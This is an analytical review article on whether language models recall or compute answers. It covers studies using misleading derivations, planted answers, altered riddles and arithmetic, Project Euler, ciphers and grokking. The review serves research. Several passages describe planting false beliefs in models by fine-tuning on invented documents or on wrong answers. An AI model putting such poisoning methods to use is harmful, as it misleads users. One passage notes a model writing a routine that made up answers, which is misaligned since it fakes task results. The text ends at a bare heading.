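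They had also changed numbers on GSM8K but inserted misleading statements on the other two, so they ran the missing combinations. Misleading statements on GSM8K led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. A model that can easily solve a problem can recover from a bad step, but one that depends on its text is less able to. The anachronisms don't fit this pattern, since the models needed no derivation there but still followed a false one. One difference is that Cox and colleagues replaced the whole derivation, leaving no correct steps to build on.

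### Recalled or worked out?

None of these tests separates recall from silent computation, but the type of question sometimes makes one more likely. A model has to recall the meaning of "New World Order", but it is unlikely to have stored many of the totals for the sums that Lanham and colleagues used, because there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and far more combinations of eight or sixteen. When a large model gave the same total with and without a derivation, it had probably calculated the total rather than recalled it.

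One of the logic questions describes three books on a shelf and asks whether the black one is leftmost. The order of the books is given only in the prompt, so the model could not have recalled it from memory. Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its answers. Guessing would have changed about half of them, so the model must have worked something out from the premises without writing.

The abrupt jumps that Scalena and colleagues found are harder to classify. The model's confidence would jump if a phrase in the derivation prompted it to recall the answer, but also if a calculation reached its last step. An answer recalled with the help of the text should stay the same after small changes to the numbers in that text, yet 39% of the answers changed when a fifth of the numbers before the boundary were wrong. This favours calculation, although some of those numbers may have been the answer itself, which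 the model could have copied.

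## Which wins when memory and written reasoning disagree?

To test whether memory or written reasoning decides an answer, researchers need questions on which the two disagree. Tests of reading aloud use words like *have* in the same way, because its remembered pronunciation differs from the one spelling rules predict. Researchers can create the conflict by tampering with a model, or by altering a familiar question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong.

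Cox and colleagues used misleading derivations, which changed only the text in the model's context. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also changed the model's memory. They propose that reasoning and retrieval operate at the same time and compete to determine the final answer.

### Tampering with both routes

Wang and colleagues interfered with the reasoning by letting a model write its derivation, adding a misleading cue such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", and having the model answer again. They interfered with memory by fine-tuning the model to give a wrong answer directly after the question. In multiple-choice tests, they planted the wrong answer to which the model already assigned the highest probability.

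They tested 11 open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, GPQA and ARC, a collection of school science questions. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the tampering. Four of the models also answered free-form questions, for which GPT-5-mini made up the wrong answers, with these results:

| Model | Cue alone | Planted answer alone | Both, same wrong answer | Conflict: follows cue | Conflict: follows memory |
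|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.3% | 32.0% | 65.2% | 45.8% | 18.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 77.2% | 12.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi4-mini | 35.2% | 9.5% | 43.1% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9% | 14.5% | 34.0% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

Either kind of tampering can change an answer, and the two together change more answers. The combined effect is close to what two independent chances would produce, though Wang and colleagues call it a synergy. If the two were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds for R1-Llama-8B would be 1 − (1 − 0.563)(1 − 0.320) = 70%, slightly more than the 65% they observed. For the other three models, the same calculation gives 75%, 41% and 30%, slightly less than they observed.

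When the cue and the planted answer disagreed, three models followed the cue more often than their memory, and R1-Qwen-7B did the opposite. Qwen3-8B gave neither answer 63% of the time, presumably because it still had access to its original derivation, which supported the correct answer.

In a race between independent processes, adding a rival can only reduce how often each of the others wins. But R1-Qwen-7B gave the planted answer more often when a cue pointed to a different answer (55.2% of the time) than when there was no cue (29.2%), which seems inconsistent with a race. This may be because the tests also differed in how much the model had to write. Without a cue, the fine-tuned model wrote a new derivation, which could lead it back to the correct answer. In the conflict test, it received its old derivation and had less left to write.

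The cue is also a poor substitute for reasoning, because it appeals to an authority and offers no argument. In a separate test on R1-Llama-8B, it worked almost as well at the start of the derivation (60.2%) as at the end (66.5%), even though a cue at the start was followed by a complete derivation of the correct answer. These figures measure how easily a suggestion overrides a derivation, which is different from how strongly a derivation influences the answer.

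When Wang and colleagues made the fine-tuned models answer immediately, the models gave the planted answer to between 87.5% and 97.5% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the subject. When models wrote a derivation for the free-form questions, they gave the planted answer to 9.5% to 32.0% of them. The two sets of questions differed, and so did the source of the wrong answers, but the gap is so large that the derivations probably overrode most of the planted answers.

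The researchers also forced the model to answer after each step of a few derivations. In two examples where reasoning won, the planted answer's logit started high and fell as the correct answer's rose. In two where memory won, the planted answer's logit stayed higher throughout. This looks more like evidence adding up, as in DRC, than like Logan's race.

Attention heads in the middle layers best predicted which answer would win. On maths and logic questions where fine-tuning had changed R1-Llama-8B's answer, Wang and colleagues copied the activations of the most predictive 5% of heads from the original model into the fine-tuned one. This restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. They conclude that these heads control the competition, but copying the activations would have the same effect if the heads simply carried the answer and did not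 choose between routes.

### Subject, size and training

Both kinds of tampering had less effect on maths and logic questions than on other subjects. This makes sense because a model can check a remembered result in maths by working it out again, but can check a fact about cell biology only against other things it remembers. For example, the Krebs cycle takes place in the mitochondrial matrix, but after Wang and colleagues planted "intermembrane space" as the answer in R1-Qwen-7B, the model alternated between the two in its written reasoning and settled on the planted answer.

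They call this post-hoc explanation and found it more often in distilled models, which learn to reason by imitating another model's derivations, than in models trained by reinforcement learning. However, they counted every derivation that ended in the planted answer, and in some of these the model may have recalled the answer partway through instead of starting from it.

Distilled models also followed both cues and planted answers more often. The two groups came from different developers and had different base models, so the training method may not be the reason. A more controlled comparison, in which the researchers trained one distilled model further by reinforcement learning, found a similar difference. After this training, R1-Llama-8B followed the cue 25.9% of the time in conflict tests, down from 37.8%, and the planted answer 26.2% of the time, down from 38.1%.

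Larger models resisted both cues and newly planted answers better than smaller ones. Wang and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on reasoning, but a strong memory of the correct answer would have the same effect. Larger models store more facts, so their resistance could come from either reasoning or memory.

### Can a model earn reward by remembering?

In reinforcement learning, a model that remembers the correct answer can earn the reward without reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that this also weakens the training signal for answers that the model did work out. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. Each attempt has an advantage,

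*A* = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1, and a model works out the correct answer in two of eight attempts. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73. If the model instead recalls the answer in four of the six attempts that would have failed, six of the eight are correct and the advantage of each falls to 0.58. Recalled answers then get the same reward as derived ones, and training strengthens the successful derivations less.

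A related experiment shows that reinforcement learning can lead a model to recall memorised answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had trained with spurious rewards, such as rewards for incorrect answers. After this training, the model solved 128 MATH-500 problems that it had previously got wrong. Weakening 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever a probe detected signs of memorisation made 19 of those answers wrong again. The other 109 stayed correct, so recall may explain only part of the gain, or the intervention may have missed some of the recall. The experiment also does not show that recall earned a reward, since the rewards did not depend on correct answers.

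Wang and colleagues' remedy is Forgetting-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, or FARL. After each GRPO update, an unlearning step makes the model less likely to give the correct answer straight after the question. It minimises

loss = β log(1 + exp(*d*))

where β sets the strength of the step and *d* is the average change in the log probability of the answer's tokens compared with an earlier copy of the model. If nothing has changed, *d* is 0. As the answer becomes less likely without a derivation, *d* becomes negative and the loss falls. The model can still earn its reward by writing a derivation that leads to the answer.

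Two distilled models were trained on 1,353 maths and logic questions from MMLU. The middle columns show how often each model followed the cue and how often it followed the planted answer when the cue and the planted answer disagreed.

| Model | Further training | Follows cue | Follows memory | Accuracy, maths and logic | Accuracy, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | None | 37.8% | 38.1% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
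| | GRPO | 25.9% | 26.2% | 86.9% | 74.5% |
| | FARL | 19.7% | 23.4% | 89.1% | 75.7% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | None | 76.2% | 5.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| | GRPO | 35.6% | 23.1% | 93.2% | 71.2% |
| | FARL | 29.5% | 20.1% | 92.4% | 72.4% |

FARL's advantage over GRPO is small. The researchers emphasise a 22.8% improvement in R1-Llama-8B's accuracy, but this is relative to the model before any further training. GRPO alone gained 14.4 of the 16.6 points. On maths and logic, R1-Qwen-7B did slightly better with GRPO, although the researchers write that FARL gave the strongest improvement. They also report that FARL led to a 60.4% reduction in how often tampering misled R1-Qwen-7B, but the combined rate fell from 82.1% to 49.6%, a reduction of 39.6%.

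R1-Qwen-7B also followed its memory more often after training. One reason may be that it followed the cue much less often, which left more questions on which it could give the planted answer. Another problem is that the unlearning step penalises any correct answer given without a derivation, so it suppresses latent computation as well as recall.

### Do planted answers behave like ordinary knowledge?

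A planted answer is a single association that contradicts what the model knew before. Facts learned in pretraining usually have many other facts to support them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this support matters by implanting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

The most successful method was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with the false fact. The model then used the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven, factored it into estimates of bakeries' maintenance costs, and defended it in debates. Editing the facts directly into the model's weights, one sentence at a time, produced much shallower changes. Fine-tuning on documents worked less well for absurd claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used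 that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

In Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning hardly weakened the beliefs that came from documents, even when the researchers asked the model to look for contradictions. Wang and colleagues' planted answers, which had no supporting documents, were much easier to override. Their experiments may therefore underestimate how often well-established knowledge beats a derivation.

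Planted answers may also be unusually strong in that the model nearly always gave them immediately, but rarely answered immediately from its ordinary knowledge in this format. Before any tampering, the model was right only 26.1% of the time when it had to answer without a derivation, about the same as guessing among four options, and 71.3% of the time with one.

Wang and colleagues also report that models still gave the planted answers when the questions were reworded, but their figures for the reworded questions are identical to those for the original ones in all 11 subjects and question sets. Some of these figures, such as 97.5%, would be impossible with one paraphrase for each of the 50 questions they sampled. A copying error seems likely, so it remains unclear whether the models had linked the answer to the question's meaning or only to its wording.

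Knowledge that researchers add can also be less durable than original knowledge. In an extreme case from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), unrelated fine-tuning reduced the success rate of 1,000 edits to Llama 2 from 93.23% to 50.45%. Durability depends on the editing method, though. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), facts added with the MALMEN method survived about as well as original knowledge in three of four kinds of later training.

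### Riddles without the trick

Altering a familiar question avoids these problems, because the memory comes from ordinary training. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

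Nine models answered every question 10 times, with a one-sentence explanation each time. A hundred adults answered six questions each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

In the researchers' regressions, a model's odds of answering correctly were about 11 times higher for the original riddles than for the altered ones, while a person's were about five times higher for the altered ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models had probably read most of the riddles, while the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. It therefore does not show how someone who remembered the original would handle the altered version.

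Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick. The models may have recalled the original answers, but they may also have invented tricks because a question ending "How is this possible?" suggests that there is one. To test for memory, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. For each standard deviation increase in how well a model did this, the odds of a correct answer were 43% higher on the original riddle and 24% lower on the altered version. A general habit of looking for tricks would not depend on how well the model knew the particular riddle.

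A strong memory does not have to win. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, as many as Claude Opus 4.6, but looked for a trick in only about 3% of its answers to altered versions, compared with at least 36% for every other model. Hidden reasoning may have helped. Fascendini and colleagues state that no model used a thinking mode, but they left Gemini on its default settings, and users could not switch off reasoning in its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, scored only 47.0% on the altered riddles, so if it used hidden reasoning too, such reasoning is not enough by itself.

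Most of these models answered without writing out their reasoning, so memory competed only with silent computation. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, included models that write long derivations. They made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles that made them trivial. OpenAI's o1 solved 86.7% of the originals but 59.8% of the easy versions, and the later o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%.

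One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Proving that they can never all become the same colour takes a clever argument. The easy version changes the number of purple chameleons to 15, so each can meet a yellow one and all end up maroon. For this version, o1 still used the argument from the original, though it reached the correct answer. For 22 of the 97 easy puzzles, o1 wrote almost the whole solution to the original puzzle and got the answer wrong.

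In those cases the model recalled the derivation as well as the answer, so its memory and its written reasoning did not disagree. This may be why derivations override planted answers more easily than they override remembered answers to famous puzzles. Fine-tuning on a bare answer doesn't teach the model an argument for it, but the web has many worked solutions to well-known puzzles.

### Arithmetic with different rules

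O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, changed the rules of arithmetic instead of the wording of a question. Their benchmark applies nine rules to simple sums from GSM8K. For example, 123 + 10 equals 1,230 if the plus sign means multiplication, 138 if every result increases by 5, and 223 if one reverses the digits of both numbers, adds them, and reverses the digits of the sum. The researchers either stated the rule or let the model infer it from up to 512 examples. They also asked the models to reason step by step.

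Qwen2.5 72B answered 81.7% correctly when it had the rule but no examples, and 51.3% when it had 512 examples but no rule. GPT-5, a later model, scored 83.7% and 87.7% respectively. About a fifth of the answers are the same under ordinary arithmetic, since 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2, so a model that ignored the rule would still score about 20%.

Many wrong answers were the ordinary sums. With 64 examples, Qwen2.5 14B reverted to ordinary arithmetic on 14.5% of the questions where ordinary arithmetic gave a wrong answer. Models generally reverted less often with more examples, but Qwen2.5 72B still reverted often when the rule swapped or reversed digits.

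Replacing the operators with meaningless letters made the task much easier. After eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B answered about 29% of questions correctly when a plus sign stood for another operation, and 96.4% when a letter such as A did. The model could easily learn what a new symbol meant, so its difficulty was in overriding the usual meaning of a familiar one.

But a model that gives 133 for 123 + 10 has probably calculated the sum by the usual method rather than remembered it, since studies of activations show that models compute most sums. The reversions show the model using a familiar procedure instead of an unfamiliar one, and both procedures are computation.

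### Misreading and mistrust

A model that gives the familiar answer may also have misread the question, or noticed the change and taken it for a typo. Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of their easy puzzles with a new setting but the same logic, for example by turning chameleons into football fans who switch teams. All nine models they tested did better on the rewritten puzzles, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. The models could therefore solve more of the easy puzzles than they did in the original wording. This does not rule out misreading, because the new wording also removes any reason to mistake the puzzle for the famous one.

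O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models treat strange examples as noise. They gave Qwen2.5 14B sets of 64 examples in which every example followed a different rule. The model then reverted to ordinary arithmetic on 44.5% of questions, three times as often as when the examples were consistent, so it had evidently not treated the consistent examples as noise.

The most direct evidence comes from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, for which Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 maths problems and wrote 80 simplified puzzles. Some models reinterpreted or dismissed parts of the question. One took "permanently infertile" rabbits to be temporarily infertile, which restored Fibonacci's famous puzzle about breeding rabbits. Another treated the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi as a typo.

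To separate misreading from overriding, Jang and colleagues had another model judge whether the opening paragraphs of each answer took the changed conditions into account. They then calculated accuracy for those answers alone. For Qwen3-32B on the puzzles, the results were:

| | Took the change into account | Correct overall | Correct if it took the change into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 84% | 68% | 74% |
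| Reasoning on | 96% | 37% | 38% |

With reasoning on, the model detected the change more often but solved far fewer puzzles, so misreading cannot explain the drop. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though.

Some of the errors occur because the model treats an altered condition as a typing error. Telling Qwen3-32B to follow the conditions because the question contained no typing errors raised its accuracy on altered AIME problems from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording of the instruction, compared with 73% on the original problems. Treating a condition as a typing error may also rely on memory, since it requires some knowledge of the question's usual wording. But after using that memory to change the question, the model may compute the answer to the familiar version instead of recalling it.

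Cutting the derivation short helped more. When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy rose to 51% on the altered AIME problems but fell to 29% on the originals. This fits the idea that a longer derivation gives a model more chances to recall a familiar solution. The altered problems may also need less working, in which case the extra text mostly gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

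## Does repetition in training make retrieval win?

Instance theory predicts that retrieval takes over as a problem is repeated, and that the improvement does not carry over to other problems. Researchers can test this on a large scale with language models, because some questions appear thousands of times on the web and others hardly at all.

Project Euler offers a rough version of this test. Adikari and Herath tested three models on its problems. When the models returned a bare number instead of computing one, the number was right 44.3% of the time in the first hundred problems, whose answers are widely available online, but only 0.1% of the time after problem 400. Of the 92 matches with published answers, 91 were for problem 345 or earlier. Memories of the early answers did not help with the later problems, as instance theory predicts.

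GPT-5.4 mini returned 88 bare numbers, of which 31 were correct, while Gemini Flash 3 got 50 of 1,030 right and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11 of 725. These figures can't be used to rank the models' memories, because each model returned bare numbers for different problems. With one of the two prompts, GPT-5.4 mini also wrote a routine that made up an answer from the problem's number. It used this routine for 792 problems and got none right.

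### Well known or just easier?

The early problems are also easier, and programs that computed their answers succeeded less often on later problems. With the better of its two prompts, Gemini Flash 3 solved 83 of the first 100 problems, 61 of the second 100, 45 of the third, 25 of the fourth and 1 of the fifth. Most of those correct answers came from programs that attempted the computation. Difficulty could explain the decline, but so could memory. The web also has solution programs for the early problems, and a model can recall a program as well as a number.

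AI systems are less likely to solve harder problems even when recall can hardly help. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at problems 943 to 992, which appeared between May 2025 and April 2026. For most systems, the chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the time the five fastest people had needed. GPT-5.4 had a 50% chance of solving problems that took those people about 4.3 hours, so strong models can solve problems whose answers they have had little opportunity to memorise.

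Difficulty can explain the correct bare numbers only if the models worked them out without writing a program. That is possible for the sum of the multiples of 3 or 5, but very unlikely for problem 7, which asks for the 10,001st prime number. Recall is therefore the better explanation for most of the 92 matches. The study has no count of how often each answer appeared in the training data, so it cannot show how recall grows with each repetition.

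### A cipher that is both common and hard

Separating familiarity from difficulty requires a task that is both familiar and hard. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, *stay* becomes *fgnl*. A shift of 25 is easy to undo because moving one letter forward is the same as moving 25 back. A shift of 13 is the hardest because it takes 13 steps in either direction. It is also by far the most common shift on the web, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

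The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, which were strong models at the time. The models had to decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time. Accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, but jumped at 13. To measure the separate influences on GPT-4, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which one can write as

log odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ log *P*(input) + β₂ log *P*(output) + β₃*F* + β₄*s* + β₅ min(*s*, 26 − *s*)

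Here *s* is the shift, *F* is how often that shift occurs in a large sample of web text, and *P* is the probability that an older language model assigns to a string. The last term counts the steps in the shorter direction. Frequency, difficulty and the probability of the correct answer all had highly significant effects. However, the evidence for frequency comes mainly from the jump at a shift of 13, because other common shifts, such as 1 and 3, are also easy.

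The jump looks like evidence for instance theory, but the details fit it less well. Each cell in this table covers 100 strings.

| GPT-4's answers | Shift of 4 | Shift of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Common words: correct | 53% | 70% |
| Common words: correct after a mistake in the steps | 34% | 55% |
| Nonsense strings: correct | 8% | 26% |
| Nonsense strings: correct after a mistake in the steps | 1% | 19% |

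GPT-4 often gave the right answer even though the letters in its written derivation spelled something else. Some of these corrections need no memory of the cipher, since a model can guess that *staz* should be *stay*. But corrections were more common with a shift of 13, and Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for that shift the model had two "paths", one through its written steps and one straight from the coded text to the answer. They think it may have weighed the two paths against each other, which would be blending rather than a race.

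Memorising whole coded words could explain such corrections for *mariner* but not for *xcbrouw*, which the model is very unlikely to have seen in code. Yet GPT-4 recovered from mistakes on nonsense strings 19 times with a shift of 13 and only once with a shift of 4. So practice with the cipher helped with new items, which seems to contradict instance theory. The contradiction disappears if the practised items are letters rather than words. A shift of 13 swaps A with N, B with O and so on, so a model that has memorised these 13 pairs can decode any string. Logan's subjects did something similar when they memorised sums such as A + 5 = F. Recalling the pairs would then be one step in a latent computation.

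### Has GPT-4.1 memorised two-digit sums?

Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a similar inference about arithmetic in *Sense and Sensitivity*, a study of code. They asked ten models to predict the output of short functions that add different numbers to an input or subtract them from it, and placed each function among up to 80 unrelated ones. Most models did much worse when the function was in the middle of the text, but GPT-4.1 was almost perfect at every position.

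The researchers suspected that GPT-4.1 was recalling the sums, so they made the numbers longer. The function's position still made no difference with three-digit numbers, but with four-digit numbers, accuracy dropped by up to 31 percentage points when the function was in the middle. They concluded that the model had memorised two-digit arithmetic.

This is weak evidence of stored sums. The model still had to find the right lines and read the numbers from them, which it can't do by recalling memorised arithmetic. The three-digit result is also hard to explain with stored sums, because there are far too many pairs of three-digit numbers for each sum to be common on the web. A simpler explanation is that short sums are easy enough for GPT-4.1 to compute reliably even when the surrounding text makes the task harder. Studies of other models' activations found that those models build two-digit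 sums from smaller memorised pieces.

### Tracing tokens to the training data

Comparing tasks shows whether familiarity matters overall, but not where in a derivation memory has its effect. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed STIM, which scores individual tokens. They used OLMo 2 13B, an open model whose training text anyone can search.

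For each token, STIM takes the 20 candidates that the model considered most probable. It then counts how often each candidate follows the preceding words in the training text. The local score is

local score = ρ(*P*(*x*ᵢ | *p*), *f*(*w*, *x*ᵢ)) for *i* = 1, …, 20

where *P*(*x*ᵢ | *p*) is the model's probability for candidate *x*ᵢ given all the text so far, and *f*(*w*, *x*ᵢ) is how often that candidate follows *w* in the training text. *w* is the longest run of preceding words that appears there followed by the token the model chose. The symbol ρ stands for a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model's ranking of the candidates matches their ranking by frequency and −1 if it is the exact reverse.

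In one example, the model had to count how often *pitanga*, a fruit, appeared in a list, and it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, and the local score for the 5 was 0.81. STIM also calculates a long-range score, based on how often the candidates occur together with influential words in the question, and a mid-range score, which does the same for words the model has already written. For the 5, these were only 0.03 and 0.24. The model had apparently continued a familiar phrase instead of counting.

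The researchers collected wrong answers on four tasks and had GPT-4o mark the wrong tokens in the first faulty step. They repeated this with rarer versions of each task, such as those with binary numbers, decimals, unusual fruits or longer lists. The table gives the share of wrong tokens for which the local score was the highest of the three scores.

| Task | Common inputs | Rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
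| School maths problems | 67.3% | 47.4% |
| Formulas from those problems | 51.7% | 44.3% |
| Counting | 52.0% | 66.3% |
| Capitalising book titles | 64.7% | 64.9% |

STIM assigns every wrong token to whichever source scores highest, even if all three scores are low, so the first figure does not show that local memory caused two-thirds of the errors. In one of the paper's examples, STIM attributes an error to the question with a local score of −0.19 and a mid-range score of 0.09. A high score is also only a correlation. Models learn to predict training text, so their probabilities will tend to follow its frequencies even when they have computed the answer. The scores do provide some information about errors, since the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a random token.

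### Memory and rare questions

Instance theory predicts less retrieval for rare questions, but the highest of the three STIM scores tended to be greater for rare inputs in three of the four tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that models fall back on memorised patterns when the input is unfamiliar. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on common inputs, but lower scores on rare inputs.

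These findings can be reconciled with instance theory, because STIM measures a different kind of memory. An instance records one problem and its answer, whereas STIM detects common phrases and associations, which may come from text about different problems. A model with no stored answer to a rare question could still produce a familiar phrase that doesn't fit, much as *riddle* and *middle* influence a reader of *biddle*. As questions became rarer, the model would then be less likely to retrieve the answer and more likely to make errors from other memories.

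Accuracy on the maths problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6% with the rare versions, but here too the rare versions are harder, because they use binary or larger numbers. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the decline comes from rarity and how much from difficulty.

Capitalising book titles gives the clearest sign of useful recall. OLMo 2 capitalised 87.5% of titles correctly when it answered directly but only 26.7% when it wrote out the steps. It had probably seen many of these titles correctly capitalised in training, so it could recall them, whereas each written step was another chance to make a mistake. When the task was to capitalise only the first letter of the last word, a form rare on the web, 47.8% of direct answers were correct, compared with 53.1% of answers with steps. Writing out the steps seems to have interfered with accurate recall on the ordinary task, though the researchers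 did not check whether the model did better on titles that appeared more often in training.

In Logan's race model, a person can respond as soon as they retrieve an answer from memory, but a language model told to write out the steps first must do so before answering. If those steps contain an error, its final answer may follow the error even if it could have recalled the correct title at the start.

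### Does every encounter leave a trace?

Logan assumed that each encounter stores a separate instance. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that language models need substantial repetition to memorize text verbatim and that most training sequences leave no detectable trace. Each encounter could still have a small effect, and these effects could add up until the model can recite the text. Remembering a short answer may also take fewer repetitions than reciting a passage.

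The idea of separate records is harder to defend. *Position* describes work in which researchers transplanted activations between models to find which components produced memorised text. More than half of the transplants that reproduced a memorised token relied only on components that also serve general language modelling. This overlap would explain why attempts to remove memories often make a model worse overall. Practice on one item can therefore affect how the model handles others, which Logan's theory does not allow for.

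### When practice favours the general method

Small networks sometimes show a pattern called grokking during training. The network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then suddenly learns to solve new ones too after much more training on the same examples. Here, practice moves the network from memory to computation, the reverse of what Logan described.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied this mainly with addition that wraps round at 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. A network trained on some of the 12,769 possible sums can store each answer or learn a method that works for all of them. The researchers argue that the network memorises answers faster than it learns the general method, but that the general method is more efficient, meaning it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights.

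Efficiency matters because of weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights. Training then minimises

loss = prediction error + α × ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once the network has memorised the examples, its prediction error is already low. It can still reduce the loss by shifting weight from the stored answers to the general method.

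Memory becomes less efficient as the number of different examples grows, because each new one has to be stored, while the general method's efficiency stays the same. Suppose, to simplify, that each stored answer takes one unit of resources and the general method takes 1,000. Memory then uses fewer resources for 500 sums, and the general method uses fewer for 5,000. Varma and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised. With more examples, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that used the general method did not.

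If the argument is right, a network should go back to memorising when most of its training examples are removed. The researchers trained networks until they could solve every sum, then continued training on only a small part of the data. Below a critical number of examples, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they called "ungrokking". As they had predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not change this critical number. Close to it, at least 6 of 200 networks ended up with a mixture of both routes and solved only some of the other sums.

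Practice had the opposite effect on Logan's subjects because they started with a working algorithm that practice did not change, and they could store extra instances without penalty. The networks started with neither route, had to learn both from the same examples, and were penalised for storing answers. Logan also counted how often a person met one problem, whereas grokking depends on the number of different problems. A network trained repeatedly on a few sums comes to rely on memory, as his subjects did. A language model's training data contains both cases: many web pages repeat the answer to Project Euler's first problem, which favours a stored answer, while the wide variety of written sums favours a method for addition.

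Grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, so Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. A general method also doesn't always replace memory. In *Reason to Rote*, the networks learned to add first and memorised the wrong sums later, because no method of addition could produce those answers.

Variety may also make what a model learns more durable. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports results from a numbers game in which the model searches for an arithmetic expression. A model trained on 579 successful solutions, almost eight times each, lost nearly all its accuracy within 20 updates of unrelated training. A model trained on thousands of solutions, most of them seen about once, kept its accuracy. The comparison does not show that the first model was recalling solutions, since repetition could also produce a general skill that is easily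 disrupted.

### A race to be learned

Whether a model retrieves or computes an answer can depend on how quickly it learns each method, even when it has plenty of capacity to memorize. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) compares memory with in-context learning, in which a model uses information from its prompt without changing its weights. In-context learning doesn't require calculation, but like computation, it works for items the model has never seen.

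Their network received 100 items, each with one of two labels, followed by a copy of one of those items without its label. The items came from a fixed set in which each item always had the same label, so the network could either find the label in the prompt or remember it from training. It memorised the labels and did not learn to use the prompt when the set had far fewer than about 10,000 items, but learned to use the prompt without memorising the labels when the set had far more.

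Nguyen and Reddy found that the network had enough capacity to memorise the larger sets but needed more time to do so. The time to memorise *K* items grew as *K*^0.7, so ten times as many items took about five times as long. The time to learn to use the prompt depended on *N*, the number of items in the prompt, but not on *K*. Whichever route the network learned first removed most of the errors, which left little pressure to learn the other.

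The two routes tie when *K*^0.7 is proportional to *N*, where *K* is the number of items and *N* is the length of the prompt. The threshold number of items at which the outcome changes should therefore grow as about *N*^1.43, so doubling the prompt length should raise it by a factor of about 2.7. The measured exponent was 1.41. Of about 250 networks trained close to the threshold, on 9,666 items each, most either learned to use the prompt fairly early or never did, and the random starting weights were enough to determine which happened.

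This race takes place over the whole of training, whereas Logan's takes place each time someone sees a problem. Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model of the trained network blends the two routes when it answers, by adding their contributions to the logit. Two routes can therefore race to be learned during training and still be blended when the network answers.

If training continues for long enough, a network that learned early to use the prompt slowly finishes memorising the items and can lose the ability to use the prompt. In these experiments, it lost this ability only when the researchers penalised large weights more heavily in the attention part than in the part that memorises. Under that condition, later training favours memory, as Logan's theory predicts.

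### Rivals that help each other

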